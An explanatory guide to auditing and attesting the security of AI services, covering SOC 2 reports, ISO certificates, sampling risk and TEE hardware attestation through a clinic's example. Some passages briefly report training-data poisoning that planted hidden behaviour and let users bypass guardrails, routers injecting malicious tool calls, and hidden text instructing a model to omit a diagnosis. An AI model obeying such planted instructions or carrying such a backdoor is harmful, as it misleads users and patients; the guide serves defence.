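# Evidence that an AI system is confidential, intact and available: audits, tests and attestation

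## What is claimed, and what counts as evidence

Information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Data are confidential when only authorised parties can read them. They have integrity when nobody has altered or replaced them without authority. A system is available when it responds to requests within the agreed time and at the agreed quality. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), grades the harm that losing each property could cause as low, moderate or high. Its definition of integrity, which the archival research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, also includes authenticity, meaning that the data must come from where they appear to come from.

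Companies that sell access to AI systems claim that those systems are confidential, intact and available. For example, a clinic might pay a reseller for access to a language model that summarises patient notes. The reseller forwards each request to an inference provider, a company that runs a model and returns its answers to customers. The reseller tells the clinic that patient data stay private, that the summaries come from a particular well-known model, and that the service will be available when the doctors need it. Someone at the clinic has to decide whether to believe these claims, and an auditor or a health regulator may ask why they did. The clinic needs assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant can examine.

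### The three properties, asset by asset

The claim that an AI system is secure means little unless the claimant specifies which part. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies confidentiality to four assets: users' prompts, the model's answers, its training data, and its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Confidentiality, integrity and availability each require something different for each asset.

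| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Only authorised parties can read the patient notes | The notes reach the model as the clinic sent them | The service accepts the request |
| Answers | Only authorised parties can read the summary | The summary is what the named model produced from those notes | The summary arrives in time to be useful |
| Training data | Outsiders cannot obtain the records | Nobody has planted or changed records | The developer can still reach the data to retrain or investigate |
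| Weights | Nobody can copy the model without permission | The server runs the weights that the developer released | Enough machines have the model loaded |

Prompts leaked from Chat & Ask AI, a chat app with a claimed user base of more than 50 million. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* described exposed chats about suicide and drug-making. According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), an independent researcher reported reaching 300 million messages from over 25 million users through an exposed database. The app is a wrapper around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the leak occurred at an intermediary, and the clinic's reseller is also an intermediary.

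Answers can be changed on their way from the model to the customer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 routers, services that pass requests on to model providers. Nine inserted malicious tool calls, which are instructions for the customer's own software to carry out, and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. A reseller running such a router could also change a dose in a summary. However, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, screened 3,332 responses from such services and confirmed no injected content, though they sent harmless standalone requests that might not provoke an attack.

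For training data, Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

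Theft is the main worry with weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that thieves took research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies. The stolen material may not have included weights, but anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards its developer built around it.

Failures of availability are easier to see. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models returned more errors than usual for 1 hour 18 minutes. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists the programming interface that businesses use among the affected services.

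Integrity does not mean that an answer is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the integrity of an answer in one line:

Output = Program(Input)

Integrity means that the answer is what the named program gives for the input the user sent. A model that misreads a note and invents an allergy can still meet this requirement. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), for example, counts protection against incorrect and unreliable responses as part of integrity. The narrow sense is more useful to someone checking a supplier, because tampering is a departure from a specific program's output, whereas judging whether a summary is medically right takes a doctor.

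### Hashes, signatures and protected memory

Much of the technical evidence for these properties relies on three tools. The first is the hash, a short string that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same file by comparing hashes, without sending the file.

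A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since it was signed. The check does not show whether the message is true.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a machine, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its memory. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The protection is meant to hold even when an attacker controls the operating system. When software loads into a TEE, the hardware computes a hash of the code and settings, called the measurement, which a chip can sign.

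### Two meanings of "attestation"

Accountants and chip designers use the word "attestation" for different things, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. RAND's page, for example, lists memory-protecting technology from AMD and Intel under the same heading as IBM's software for governing the use of AI models.

In accounting, attestation starts with a company's statement about itself, which the US standards call an assertion. O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms* defines an assertion as any declaration about whether a subject matter accords with stated criteria. "We delete customer prompts as our policy requires" would be one. An independent accountant gathers evidence until they have reasonable assurance that the subject matter is free from material misstatement and then, according to Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, expresses an opinion in a written report. The SOC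 2 reports that cloud companies give customers are attestation reports. Newer rules, which CPA Academy says apply to reports dated from 15 June 2022, add a "direct examination", in which the accountant evaluates the subject matter without first requiring the company's assertion.

Hardware attestation is a report, signed by a chip, that identifies the software loaded on a machine. Someone compares the measurement in the report with the one that approved software should produce, rather than forming an opinion.

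An accountant's audit and a chip's attestation can't replace each other. An accountant can check whether staff follow the deletion policy and whether former employees still have passwords, which no chip can measure. A chip can identify the code on a server now, while the accountant may have last checked months ago. A clinic told that a service is "attested" should ask who signed the attestation and exactly what it covers.

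### Who vouches for whom in a hardware attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the parties their usual names. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it for information rather than as a formal standard. In one of its examples, a healthcare system in the same position as the clinic refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state.

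The attester is the machine being checked, here the provider's server, and it produces the signed report. The verifier checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement that approved software should produce. A reference value provider supplies that value. The endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches that chips of this kind take measurements and sign reports properly. The relying party is whoever acts on the verifier's result, here the clinic deciding whether to send the notes.

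In this chain, the clinic trusts the verifier and expresses that trust by storing the verifier's public key or certificate. The verifier trusts the manufacturer in the same way. The chain ends in a component that has an endorsement but no report, which engineers call the root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the thing trusted. The clinic still has to make that choice, though an attestation can inform it.

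The standard lets one organisation hold several roles. If the provider owns the server, runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, a passing result shows only that the server matches the provider's own reference values. The clinic does better if it runs the verifier itself or chooses an outside one. This is straightforward in what the RFC calls the background-check model, where the relying party receives the raw report and forwards it to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester gets its result from the verifier beforehand and presents that result to each customer.

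### Ranking the evidence by what one must trust

With any kind of evidence, the clinic still has to trust someone or something, but whom or what it has to trust depends on the kind. The list below is ordered from the most trust in the supplier to the least.

| Evidence | What the clinic must still trust | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The supplier's honesty and competence | Anything |
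| Audit opinion | The auditor's skill and independence, and the records the supplier produced | Changes since the audit, and well-made deception |
| Outside test | The tester's method, and that the supplier treats tests like ordinary traffic | Anything that leaves no mark on the answers |
| Hardware report | The chip's design and maker, and whoever supplied the reference value | Flaws in the approved software, and machines outside the TEE |
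| Mathematical proof | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof | Whatever the proven statement leaves out |

The order ranks evidence by how much trust it requires, not by how useful it is. A mathematical proof can show that Output = Program(Input) without any trust in the supplier, but the machine that computes the proof usually has to read the prompt, so the proof does not keep the patient's notes from the supplier. An audit requires much more trust, but it can cover staff, contracts and deletion routines, which no proof can cover.

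Outside tests rank in the middle because they need no cooperation from the supplier, but without it they can check only the responses a service returns. Wu and colleagues tested 20 services like the clinic's reseller by comparing their answers with those of the official provider. They point out that such a service can store every conversation while returning correct answers, and their tests would not detect this. Results can also go out of date. When they repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later on 35 service-model pairs, seven had gained or lost a warning flag.

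Audits vary widely in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. An audit at the lowest level lasts weeks and relies on what the company provides, so it can catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. At the highest level, several independent teams work continuously and use hardware attestation, among other tools, to rule out deception. In January 2026, they judged that only the lowest level was achievable immediately and that the top two were not yet feasible. A clinic that receives "an independent audit" today should assume it is near the bottom of that scale unless the audit report shows otherwise.

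Evidence about a single safeguard can be ranked too. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sets four cumulative levels: the control exists, someone has reviewed its design, measurements show that it meets a threshold fixed in advance, and an independent party has verified those measurements. If only the reseller has tested its deletion routine, the routine can reach the third level at most. If the routine misses the threshold, it stays at the second level, however thorough the testing.

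*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks records by the strongest adversary who could not have altered them undetected. The lowest grade is an AI agent's own account of what it did. The next grades, in ascending order, are logs that the provider controls, signed logs whose fingerprints an outside witness holds, and records that attested hardware produced. No grade of record reveals a compromise of the hardware's root of trust.

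Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that, for every row of the table, a record that nobody could have altered may still cover only part of the matter. One company that observed 3,413 public web addresses had to exclude 82 because its readings might have been incomplete. For 74 of these, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its instrument's limit. A signed hash of such a reading is authentic evidence about only the first eight megabytes of the page. They therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

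They also grade an audit by its weakest part. An audit gets a zero if a regulator-appointed auditor checks an AI system with the same model, using logs the system wrote about itself. They concede that the grades are rough labels and that splitting one level in two would shift the results, so the rule works better as a warning than as a measurement. The warning applies to the clinic, because even a flawless hardware report from the provider's server can't show whether a reseller read the notes before they got there.

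### Turning "your data is private" into something one can check

Nobody can test the claim "your data is private", because almost any conduct is compatible with it. It becomes testable once the supplier names the asset, the adversary, the period and the exceptions. The asset may be only the text of the notes, or also the answers and the times of the requests. The adversary may be hackers, other customers, the reseller's staff, the provider's staff, or the company that rents the provider its machines. The period may cover the time the data are in transit, the time the model is working on them, or years afterwards. Exceptions might include court orders, abuse monitoring and the copies engineers keep for fixing faults. "Zero data retention", a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers once it has processed a request, settles only some of these points, and a supplier can break it without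 any sign in the answers.

The customer has to do much of this drafting. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware-protected computing for AI agents, finds that neither the research literature nor regulatory guidance specifies a standard bundle of evidence for regulated deployments. The clinic might write its three claims like this:

1. From the moment a request leaves the clinic until the answer returns, nobody at the reseller, the provider or the provider's cloud host can read the patient note or the answer, and none of these companies keeps a copy afterwards. The reseller may keep the time and length of each request for billing. A company that receives a court order to retain copies tells the clinic within two working days, unless the law forbids it.
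2. Throughout the contract, every answer is the output of the model version that the contract names, run on the note and instructions exactly as the clinic sent them, and it reaches the clinic unchanged. If that model is down, the reseller may use one listed substitute and must mark each answer that comes from it.
3. In each calendar month, between 08:00 and 18:00 on weekdays, at least 99.5% of the clinic's requests receive a complete answer within 20 seconds, as the clinic's own software measures it. Requests during maintenance that the reseller announced a week ahead do not count.

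Wu and colleagues explain that ordinary web encryption protects each connection separately, and that a reseller of this kind decrypts the request before passing it on. The confidentiality claim is therefore false from the first patient onwards, whatever the provider does. To make it true, the clinic must either encrypt the notes so that the reseller can't read them and they are decrypted only inside protected hardware, or list the reseller as a party that may read them.

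A reseller can save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it claims to serve, which would make the integrity claim false. Evidence of integrity must also cover the whole path between the model and the user, because someone can edit the right model's answer afterwards.

Availability is the one claim that the clinic can check largely by itself, by logging its own requests, though the log covers only past performance. November 2026 had 21 weekdays, or 210 opening hours. If requests arrive evenly, the reseller can meet the claim with up to the equivalent of 63 minutes of total failure that month. IsAIDownNow recorded a 78-minute incident on Monday 23 November, from 09:50 to 11:08 UTC, during a London clinic's morning. The reseller would have broken the claim for the month if every request had failed during the incident, but would have kept it with 24 minutes to spare if half had failed.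 Anthropic reported only "elevated errors" in its notices, so the clinic would need its own log to tell how many of its requests failed.

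## Reading audit reports and certificates

A clinic that asks its reseller to support those three claims will probably first receive a SOC 2 report and perhaps a few certificates for ISO standards. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations that certified public accountants (CPAs) carry out under the rules of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), their US professional body. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, only specified parties who understand the service may receive a SOC 2 report, so the clinic usually has to request it. The report is worth requesting because a SOC 2 logo on a website gives none of the details that matter.

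### How a SOC 2 examination works

The company's managers describe the system: the service, the software and machines behind it, the people who run it and the data that pass through it. They also list their controls, which are routines and mechanisms meant to prevent or catch problems. One control might be to close a departing employee's account within a day. The managers assert that the description is accurate and that the controls are fit for their purpose, and an independent accountant tests this assertion.

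The accountant judges the controls against published criteria. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines five categories of criteria.

| Category | AICPA's wording | For the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Information and systems are "protected against unauthorized access, unauthorized disclosure of information, and damage" | Intruders and unauthorised staff stay out of the systems that handle notes |
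| Availability | Information and systems are "available for operation and use" | The reseller plans its capacity, keeps backups and rehearses recovery |
| Processing integrity | Processing is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized" | Each request goes through the process that the reseller specified |
| Confidentiality | "Information designated as confidential is protected" | The reseller limits who sees the notes and destroys them on schedule |
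| Privacy | Personal information is "collected, used, retained, disclosed, and disposed of" properly | The reseller handles patients' data as its privacy notice promises |

The table omits the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", which qualifies all five definitions in some form. In a SOC 2 examination, these objectives are mainly the company's commitments to its customers. The AICPA expects to find these commitments in contracts, service-level agreements (which set a minimum level of service) and public statements such as privacy notices. The accountant therefore tests the company largely against its own promises. If the reseller has promised to delete notes within 30 days, its controls can meet the criteria even though the clinic wanted no copies kept.

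A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. Only a Type 2 report describes the accountant's tests and their results in detail. A Type 1 report can show that the reseller has a sensible procedure for closing accounts, but not that anyone followed it. A SOC 3 report, which companies can hand out freely, includes the opinion on whether the controls worked but omits the tests.

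To test the account-closing control, the accountant might ask a manager how it works, watch someone close an account, or take a list of people who left and check when each account was closed. Asking is the weakest of these methods because it relies on the client's word. When a test shows that a control did not work as described, the accountant records an exception.

The opinion is unqualified if the accountant found no material problem, and qualified if everything was in order except for a named problem. It is adverse if the problems were serious and widespread. An accountant who could not get enough evidence disclaims any opinion. A report with an unqualified opinion can still contain exceptions, because a second control may have covered the gap.

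None of these outcomes is a certification, according to *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* in the Journal of Accountancy. A supplier that advertises itself as "SOC 2 certified" is using the wrong word, and the clinic should ask to see the opinion.

### The clinic reads the reseller's report

Suppose the reseller sends a Type 2 report with an unqualified opinion. It covers security and availability from 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026, and the clinic reads it in December 2026.

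The clinic should start with the scope. The system description might cover the reseller's customer portal and billing database but leave out the gateway, the server that decrypts each note and forwards it to the inference provider. The accountant would then have tested nothing that handles the notes in transit. To check, the clinic can trace one note from its own software to the model and back, and see whether the description includes every component on that route. The AICPA has rules for these descriptions and is revising them. O'Bannon (2026) reported in November, in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, that it had opened a consultation.

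The period ended more than eight months ago. If the reseller moved to a new provider in June, the report describes an arrangement that no longer exists. Companies often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed since the period ended. No accountant has tested that statement, so the reader has only the managers' word for it.

An accountant may report on any one or more of the five categories, and the reseller chose to leave out confidentiality. The security category covers unauthorised disclosure, so the accountant has tested passwords and access rights. But the accountant did not apply the two criteria specific to confidentiality, which concern identifying confidential information and disposing of it. The report therefore gives the clinic little evidence that its demand that nobody keep a copy is being met.

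The AICPA notes that the availability category sets no minimum level of performance. The criteria cover whether the company monitors its capacity, maintains backups and tests its recovery plans, so an accountant could give an unqualified opinion on a service that missed the clinic's 99.5% target every month.

Next, the clinic should look for subcontractors, which accountants call subservice organisations. The reseller depends on the inference provider and on a cloud host. Under the "inclusive" method, the accountant also examines the subcontractor's controls. Under the "carve-out" method, the report excludes them and lists the controls that the reseller assumes the subcontractor has. If the reseller carved out the inference provider, the reseller's accountant did not examine the controls of the company that runs the model. The accountant may have tested whether the reseller monitors its suppliers,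 which the criteria call for, but a reseller can pass that test by reading the provider's own SOC 2 report once a year. The clinic should get that report too and check whether the provider's accountant tested each control on the reseller's list.

The clinic reads the exceptions next. Suppose the accountant sampled 25 people who had left the reseller and found that two of their accounts stayed active for nine days after they left. The managers reply in the same report that they have since automated the closing of accounts. The clinic still needs to know whether those two accounts could open the gateway or its logs, and whether anyone used them in that time. The reseller can answer both questions from its own records, so a vague answer would be a bad sign.

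Last, the report lists controls that the reseller expects its customers to operate. These might include cancelling access keys when a doctor leaves and turning off prompt storage. If the clinic never turned it off, the reseller may be storing every note without contradicting the report. Customers can easily overlook this list, so the clinic should assign each item to a named member of staff.

### Why processing integrity does not test the answer

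In the definition of processing integrity, "accurate" means that output matches a specification the company writes, so the accountant may not have checked whether the summaries are right. The five criteria in this category require the company to define what its processing should do, then to control the inputs, the processing, the delivery of outputs and the storage of all three. Output must be complete, accurate and timely "in accordance with specifications".

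Schellman's *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024) associates the category with companies that process transactions, such as payroll firms. An accountant can check a payslip by recalculating it from the hours, the rate and the tax rules. A patient note has no single correct summary, so an accountant can't check a summary this way. If the reseller's specification is that the service returns whatever text the named model generates, a summary with an invented allergy meets that specification.

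The AICPA also describes processing integrity more broadly, as concerning whether a system achieves its purpose, which for a summariser is to produce correct summaries. A reseller could write a stricter specification, such as requiring a nurse to check 200 summaries a month and the reseller to withdraw the model if more than two contain an invented allergy. The accountant could then test whether the nurse did the checks and whether the reseller acted on the results. Schellman, an audit firm that sells these examinations, likewise suggests monitoring and correcting invalid outputs such as hallucinations. Even then, the accountant would be testing the checking procedure, and the clinic would have to decide whether two invented allergies in 200 summaries is tolerable.

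The processing integrity category could still help with the clinic's second claim, that every answer comes from the model named in the contract. If the specification names the model version, the accountant can inspect the gateway's settings and change log to see whether requests went to that version. The clinic may have to ask for this category, because Schellman lists it among those that companies choose least often.

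### What a sample can miss

Accountants test many controls on a sample. Suppose a control fails 5% of the time and the accountant picks 25 cases at random. Each case has a 95% chance of showing a control that worked, so the chance that all 25 look fine is

0.95^25 ≈ 0.277

or about 28%. More than a quarter of such audits would record no exception for a control that fails one time in twenty. With a failure rate p and a sample of n cases, the chance of missing every failure is (1 − p)^n.

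| True failure rate | All 25 cases look fine | All 59 cases look fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

The accountant would need to test 59 cases to bring the risk of missing a 5% failure rate below one in twenty. If 25 cases out of 25 were fine, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 11%, because a control that fails 11.3% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 25 tests. A failure rate that high may be acceptable for closing old accounts, but it would be alarming for deleting patient notes, and there the clinic should ask for stronger evidence than a clean sample of 25.

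The formula assumes that the accountant picks cases at random from a complete list. If the reseller's list of departed staff omits contractors, no sample from it will catch a contractor who still has access. For small groups, the true risk is slightly lower than the formula gives, because the accountant does not draw the same case twice. Accountants often test an automated control only once, reasoning that software treats every case alike. This holds only if nobody changed the software during the period, so the controls over software changes also matter.

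Some accountants also do the work badly. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some promise results within weeks or even hours and refer their customers to accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, of Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from certain firms would be identical apart from the client's logo. Vendors reply that their tools make the examinations cheaper and more accessible. The magazine belongs to the AICPA and its interviewees compete with the low-cost firms, so they have an interest in making the complaint. But the AICPA has also acted on it. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that in 2026 the AICPA told accountants who review other firms' work to compare several SOC 2 reports from the same firm, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes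 and tests are the same regardless of the client, the firm has not met professional standards.

The clinic can't compare five reports, but it can check whether the tests mention the reseller's own systems, whether sample sizes vary with the control, and how many results rest on inquiry alone. It can also check the accounting firm's name, the results of its last peer review, and whether a software vendor referred the client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an arrangement can threaten independence if it limits an accountant's freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

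### ISO certificates and the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must run a management system in which it identifies its risks, decides how to treat them, assigns responsibility, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Control Institute's *Audit Criteria* distinguishes between two things the auditor checks, the requirements for the management system and the controls the company has selected from the standard's annex. The company records its selection in a Statement of Applicability. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

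ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Its annex has 38 controls, which Schellman says cover topics such as AI impact assessments, data for AI systems and responsible use. The certificate shows that a company has an orderly way of making decisions about AI, but not what it decided. For example, a provider could weigh the risks of keeping prompts for 30 days, record its reasons, keep the prompts and remain certified.

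ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including the competence of their auditors. A national accreditation body checks these firms. In the United States, for example, ANAB accredited the certifier Schellman. An unaccredited firm can still issue a certificate, so the clinic should look for the accreditation body's mark on the certificate and confirm the accreditation with that body.

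The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. The matrix is a free catalogue of 243 control objectives for AI systems, and the STAR for AI programme uses it to assess companies. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire based on the matrix and publishes its answers. These are still the company's own claims, but they are public and detailed enough for a customer to hold the company to them. Level 2 requires an outside assessment.

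| Document | Who stands behind it | What the customer can read |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Independent accountant | Opinion on the description and design of controls at one date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Independent accountant | Opinion for a period, with each test and its result |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Certification firm | Scope and dates; the Statement of Applicability if the company shares it |
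| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification firm | The same, for the management of AI |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company itself | The company's answers to a published questionnaire |

The clinic will usually learn more from a Type 2 report than from a certificate, because the report includes test results as well as a verdict. A company can also combine the two in a SOC 2+ report, for which the accountant tests extra controls from another standard. Schellman offers this for the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer would then see the test results for each one.

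### What the leading AI companies hold

Large AI companies publish their certificates and offer their audit reports through "trust portals" on their websites. State of AI, an online wiki, lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report for 1 January to 30 June 2025 on OpenAI's portal, along with certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001. It also lists three related ISO standards on cloud security, personal data in public clouds and privacy management, a payment-card standard, and FedRAMP 20x, a US government scheme for approving cloud services. For Anthropic, it cites a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering the Claude programming interfaces, the web apps and audit logging. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025.

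The wiki's entries are second-hand, so the clinic should download the current documents from the portals. A report whose period ended in June 2025 would be 17 months old by December 2026, and OpenAI may well have a newer one. The clinic should also check that the report includes the product the reseller uses. A report on a company's own programming interface doesn't cover the same model running on another company's cloud, and none of these documents covers the reseller.

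### Whether SOC 2 reaches AI

Critics object that SOC 2 has no criteria specific to AI, and audit firms partly agree. Schellman wrote in 2024 that the AICPA did not design the criteria to cover all AI-specific risks, and it listed fairness, bias and safety among the gaps. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* states that SOC reports do not validate a model's logic or bias. To fill the gap, Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification and Sensiba sells "agreed-upon procedures", in which an accountant runs tests the parties have chosen and reports the results. The AICPA points out that the accountant gives no opinion in such an engagement, so the customer has to interpret the results.

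Auditors reply that the existing criteria are general enough to extend to AI. Access controls can cover prompts and model weights, controls on software changes can cover new model versions, and supplier controls can cover the companies whose models a reseller offers. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY argues that SOC reports already contain the elements an AI assessment needs, such as security, governance of development and staff competence. But the article acknowledges that no comprehensive framework exists. Danielle Supkis Cheek, of the audit software company Caseware, describes a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor first considers which risks it is trying to reduce, and this helps determine the criteria.

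The reply is mostly right about the clinic's three claims. A leaked prompt or an outage at an AI company is much like the same event at any other cloud company, and the general criteria cover both. The criteria fit less well when the risk comes from the model, for example when hidden text in a patient's letter instructs the model to leave out a diagnosis. An accountant could treat this as a risk to processing integrity, but the 2017 criteria don't direct them to do so.

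To address this, the AICPA published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria in October 2026, with new guidance on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments close on 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier. Most customers would therefore not see a report under them before 2028.

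The draft deals with AI mainly through new "points of focus" on existing criteria, according to the compliance software vendor Secureframe. A point of focus illustrates what a criterion might involve, and under the current rules an accountant does not have to assess each one. Unless the AICPA changes that rule, a provider could receive an unqualified opinion from an accountant who never examined its defences against prompt manipulation. The clinic will still have to check whether the report includes tests of those defences.

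In October 2026, the AICPA also launched an AI assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). If the reseller offers this certification, the clinic should ask for the underlying SOC 2 report and check its scope, period, categories and carve-outs in the same way.

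## Checking a hardware attestation before sending data

A hardware attestation, unlike a SOC 2 report, lets the clinic check a particular machine seconds before sending it a note. This requires the provider to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the clinic to have its own software, the client, which sends nothing until the machine passes the check.

The client has to run at the clinic, or the reseller could still read the notes before they are encrypted. The reseller can still route requests and bill for them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes this arrangement, in which the reseller's gateway passes on a prompt it can't read and handles only what travels outside the encryption.

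### One request, step by step

Two published designs give the procedure in detail. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents the encrypted version of Model Vault, a service in which the Canadian company runs its models on machines dedicated to one customer. The designs differ in places, but a request goes roughly like this:

1. When the server starts, its processor measures the software that it loads. That software then generates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE, and the private key never leaves.
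2. The client asks for evidence and sends a nonce, a random number that shows whether the reply is fresh.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, its firmware version, whether debugging is on, and a value computed from the server's public key. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, signs its own report.
4. The client, or a verifier that it trusts, checks both reports.
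5. The client encrypts the note so that only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, and sends it.
6. The server decrypts the note inside the TEE, runs the model and encrypts the answer. In the *OpenPcc* design, it also wipes the note and the model's working memory of it before the answer leaves.

Step 4 takes the most work, and the client starts it by checking the signatures. Intel and AMD embed a key in each processor, and NVIDIA embeds one in each GPU. The client follows a chain of certificates from the signature on the report up to the maker's own key, and checks that the maker has not revoked any of them. In a sample result that Intel (2026) publishes for machines with NVIDIA GPUs, the GPU's certificates expire on 31 December 9999. If someone extracted the key from such a GPU, a client that ignored revocations would accept the stolen key indefinitely.

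The client then reads the chip's security status. Makers fix flaws by issuing new firmware, and the report shows which version the chip runs. The client decides how strict to be. The *OpenPcc* client accepts a processor whose status is "OutOfDate", so its firmware check would accept a machine that lacks the latest fixes. A stricter client might refuse every server on the day a fix appears, before the provider has time to install it. The clinic could allow a grace period of, say, two weeks and refuse outdated machines after that.

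Next, the client confirms that debugging is off and compares the measurements with the reference values for approved software.

Last, it checks that the public key belongs to the machine that produced the report. A genuine report travels over a network that the provider controls, and anyone along the way could copy it and attach a different public key. The clinic would then encrypt the note for the interceptor. To prevent this, the *OpenPcc* server puts its public key into the evidence before the signing, so that one field of the signed result contains

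SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key)

where SHA-512 is a hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The client receives the nonce and the public key, computes the hash itself and compares it with the signed field. An interceptor who swaps the key can't change the field without spoiling the signature. A conventional certificate for the key would also work, but then the clinic would have to trust whoever issued it, and the provider might control the issuer.

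On AMD machines, Cohere's client creates a new nonce each time it fetches the server's key. In the prototype, the nonce instead comes from Intel's verification service, and the client relies on the result expiring after five minutes.

| Check | What can happen if the clinic skips it |
|---|---|
| Nonce or expiry time | The provider replays an old report, from before the machine's security status changed |
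| Certificates and revocation | Ordinary software poses as a TEE, or someone signs with a key stolen from a real chip |
| Firmware level | The host gets in through a flaw that the maker has already fixed |
| Debug state | The operator reads the memory of a genuine TEE with debugging tools |
| Measurements | A genuine TEE runs software that logs every note |
| Key binding | An interceptor substitutes its own key and reads the note |
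| Finishing before sending | The clinic learns of a failed check after the note has gone |

Because of the last row, evidence that arrives with the answer has limited use. Cohere includes an attestation certificate in every response. The clinic can file this certificate as a record of which software handled the request, and can refuse an answer without a valid one, but it can't take back the note it has already sent. Only the check that the client makes at the start of each session protects the note.

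### Why the processor and the GPU both need a report

On current hardware, the processor receives the note, decrypts it and passes it to the GPU. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect the note on the processor by encrypting the memory of a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on a larger one. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects it on the GPU. The two chips encrypt the connection between them, so someone who taps it inside the server sees only scrambled data.

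If the clinic checked only the processor, an approved program could pass the note to a GPU with debugging switched on. The host could read the note in the processor's memory before the GPU received it if the clinic checked only the GPU. Intel states that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE, because the processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data sent to it. Intel recommends composite attestation, in which a verifier checks both chips' evidence and returns one signed result.

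This is true of today's chips, but not of every possible design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on designing such services, describes an alternative in which only the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) can decrypt the data. The processor would pass along data it can't read, so it wouldn't need a TEE. The paper also describes the reverse, in which a protected processor is bridged to an accelerator whose protections are missing or unused. A clinic offered this second kind of system would have no signed report from the chip that runs the model.

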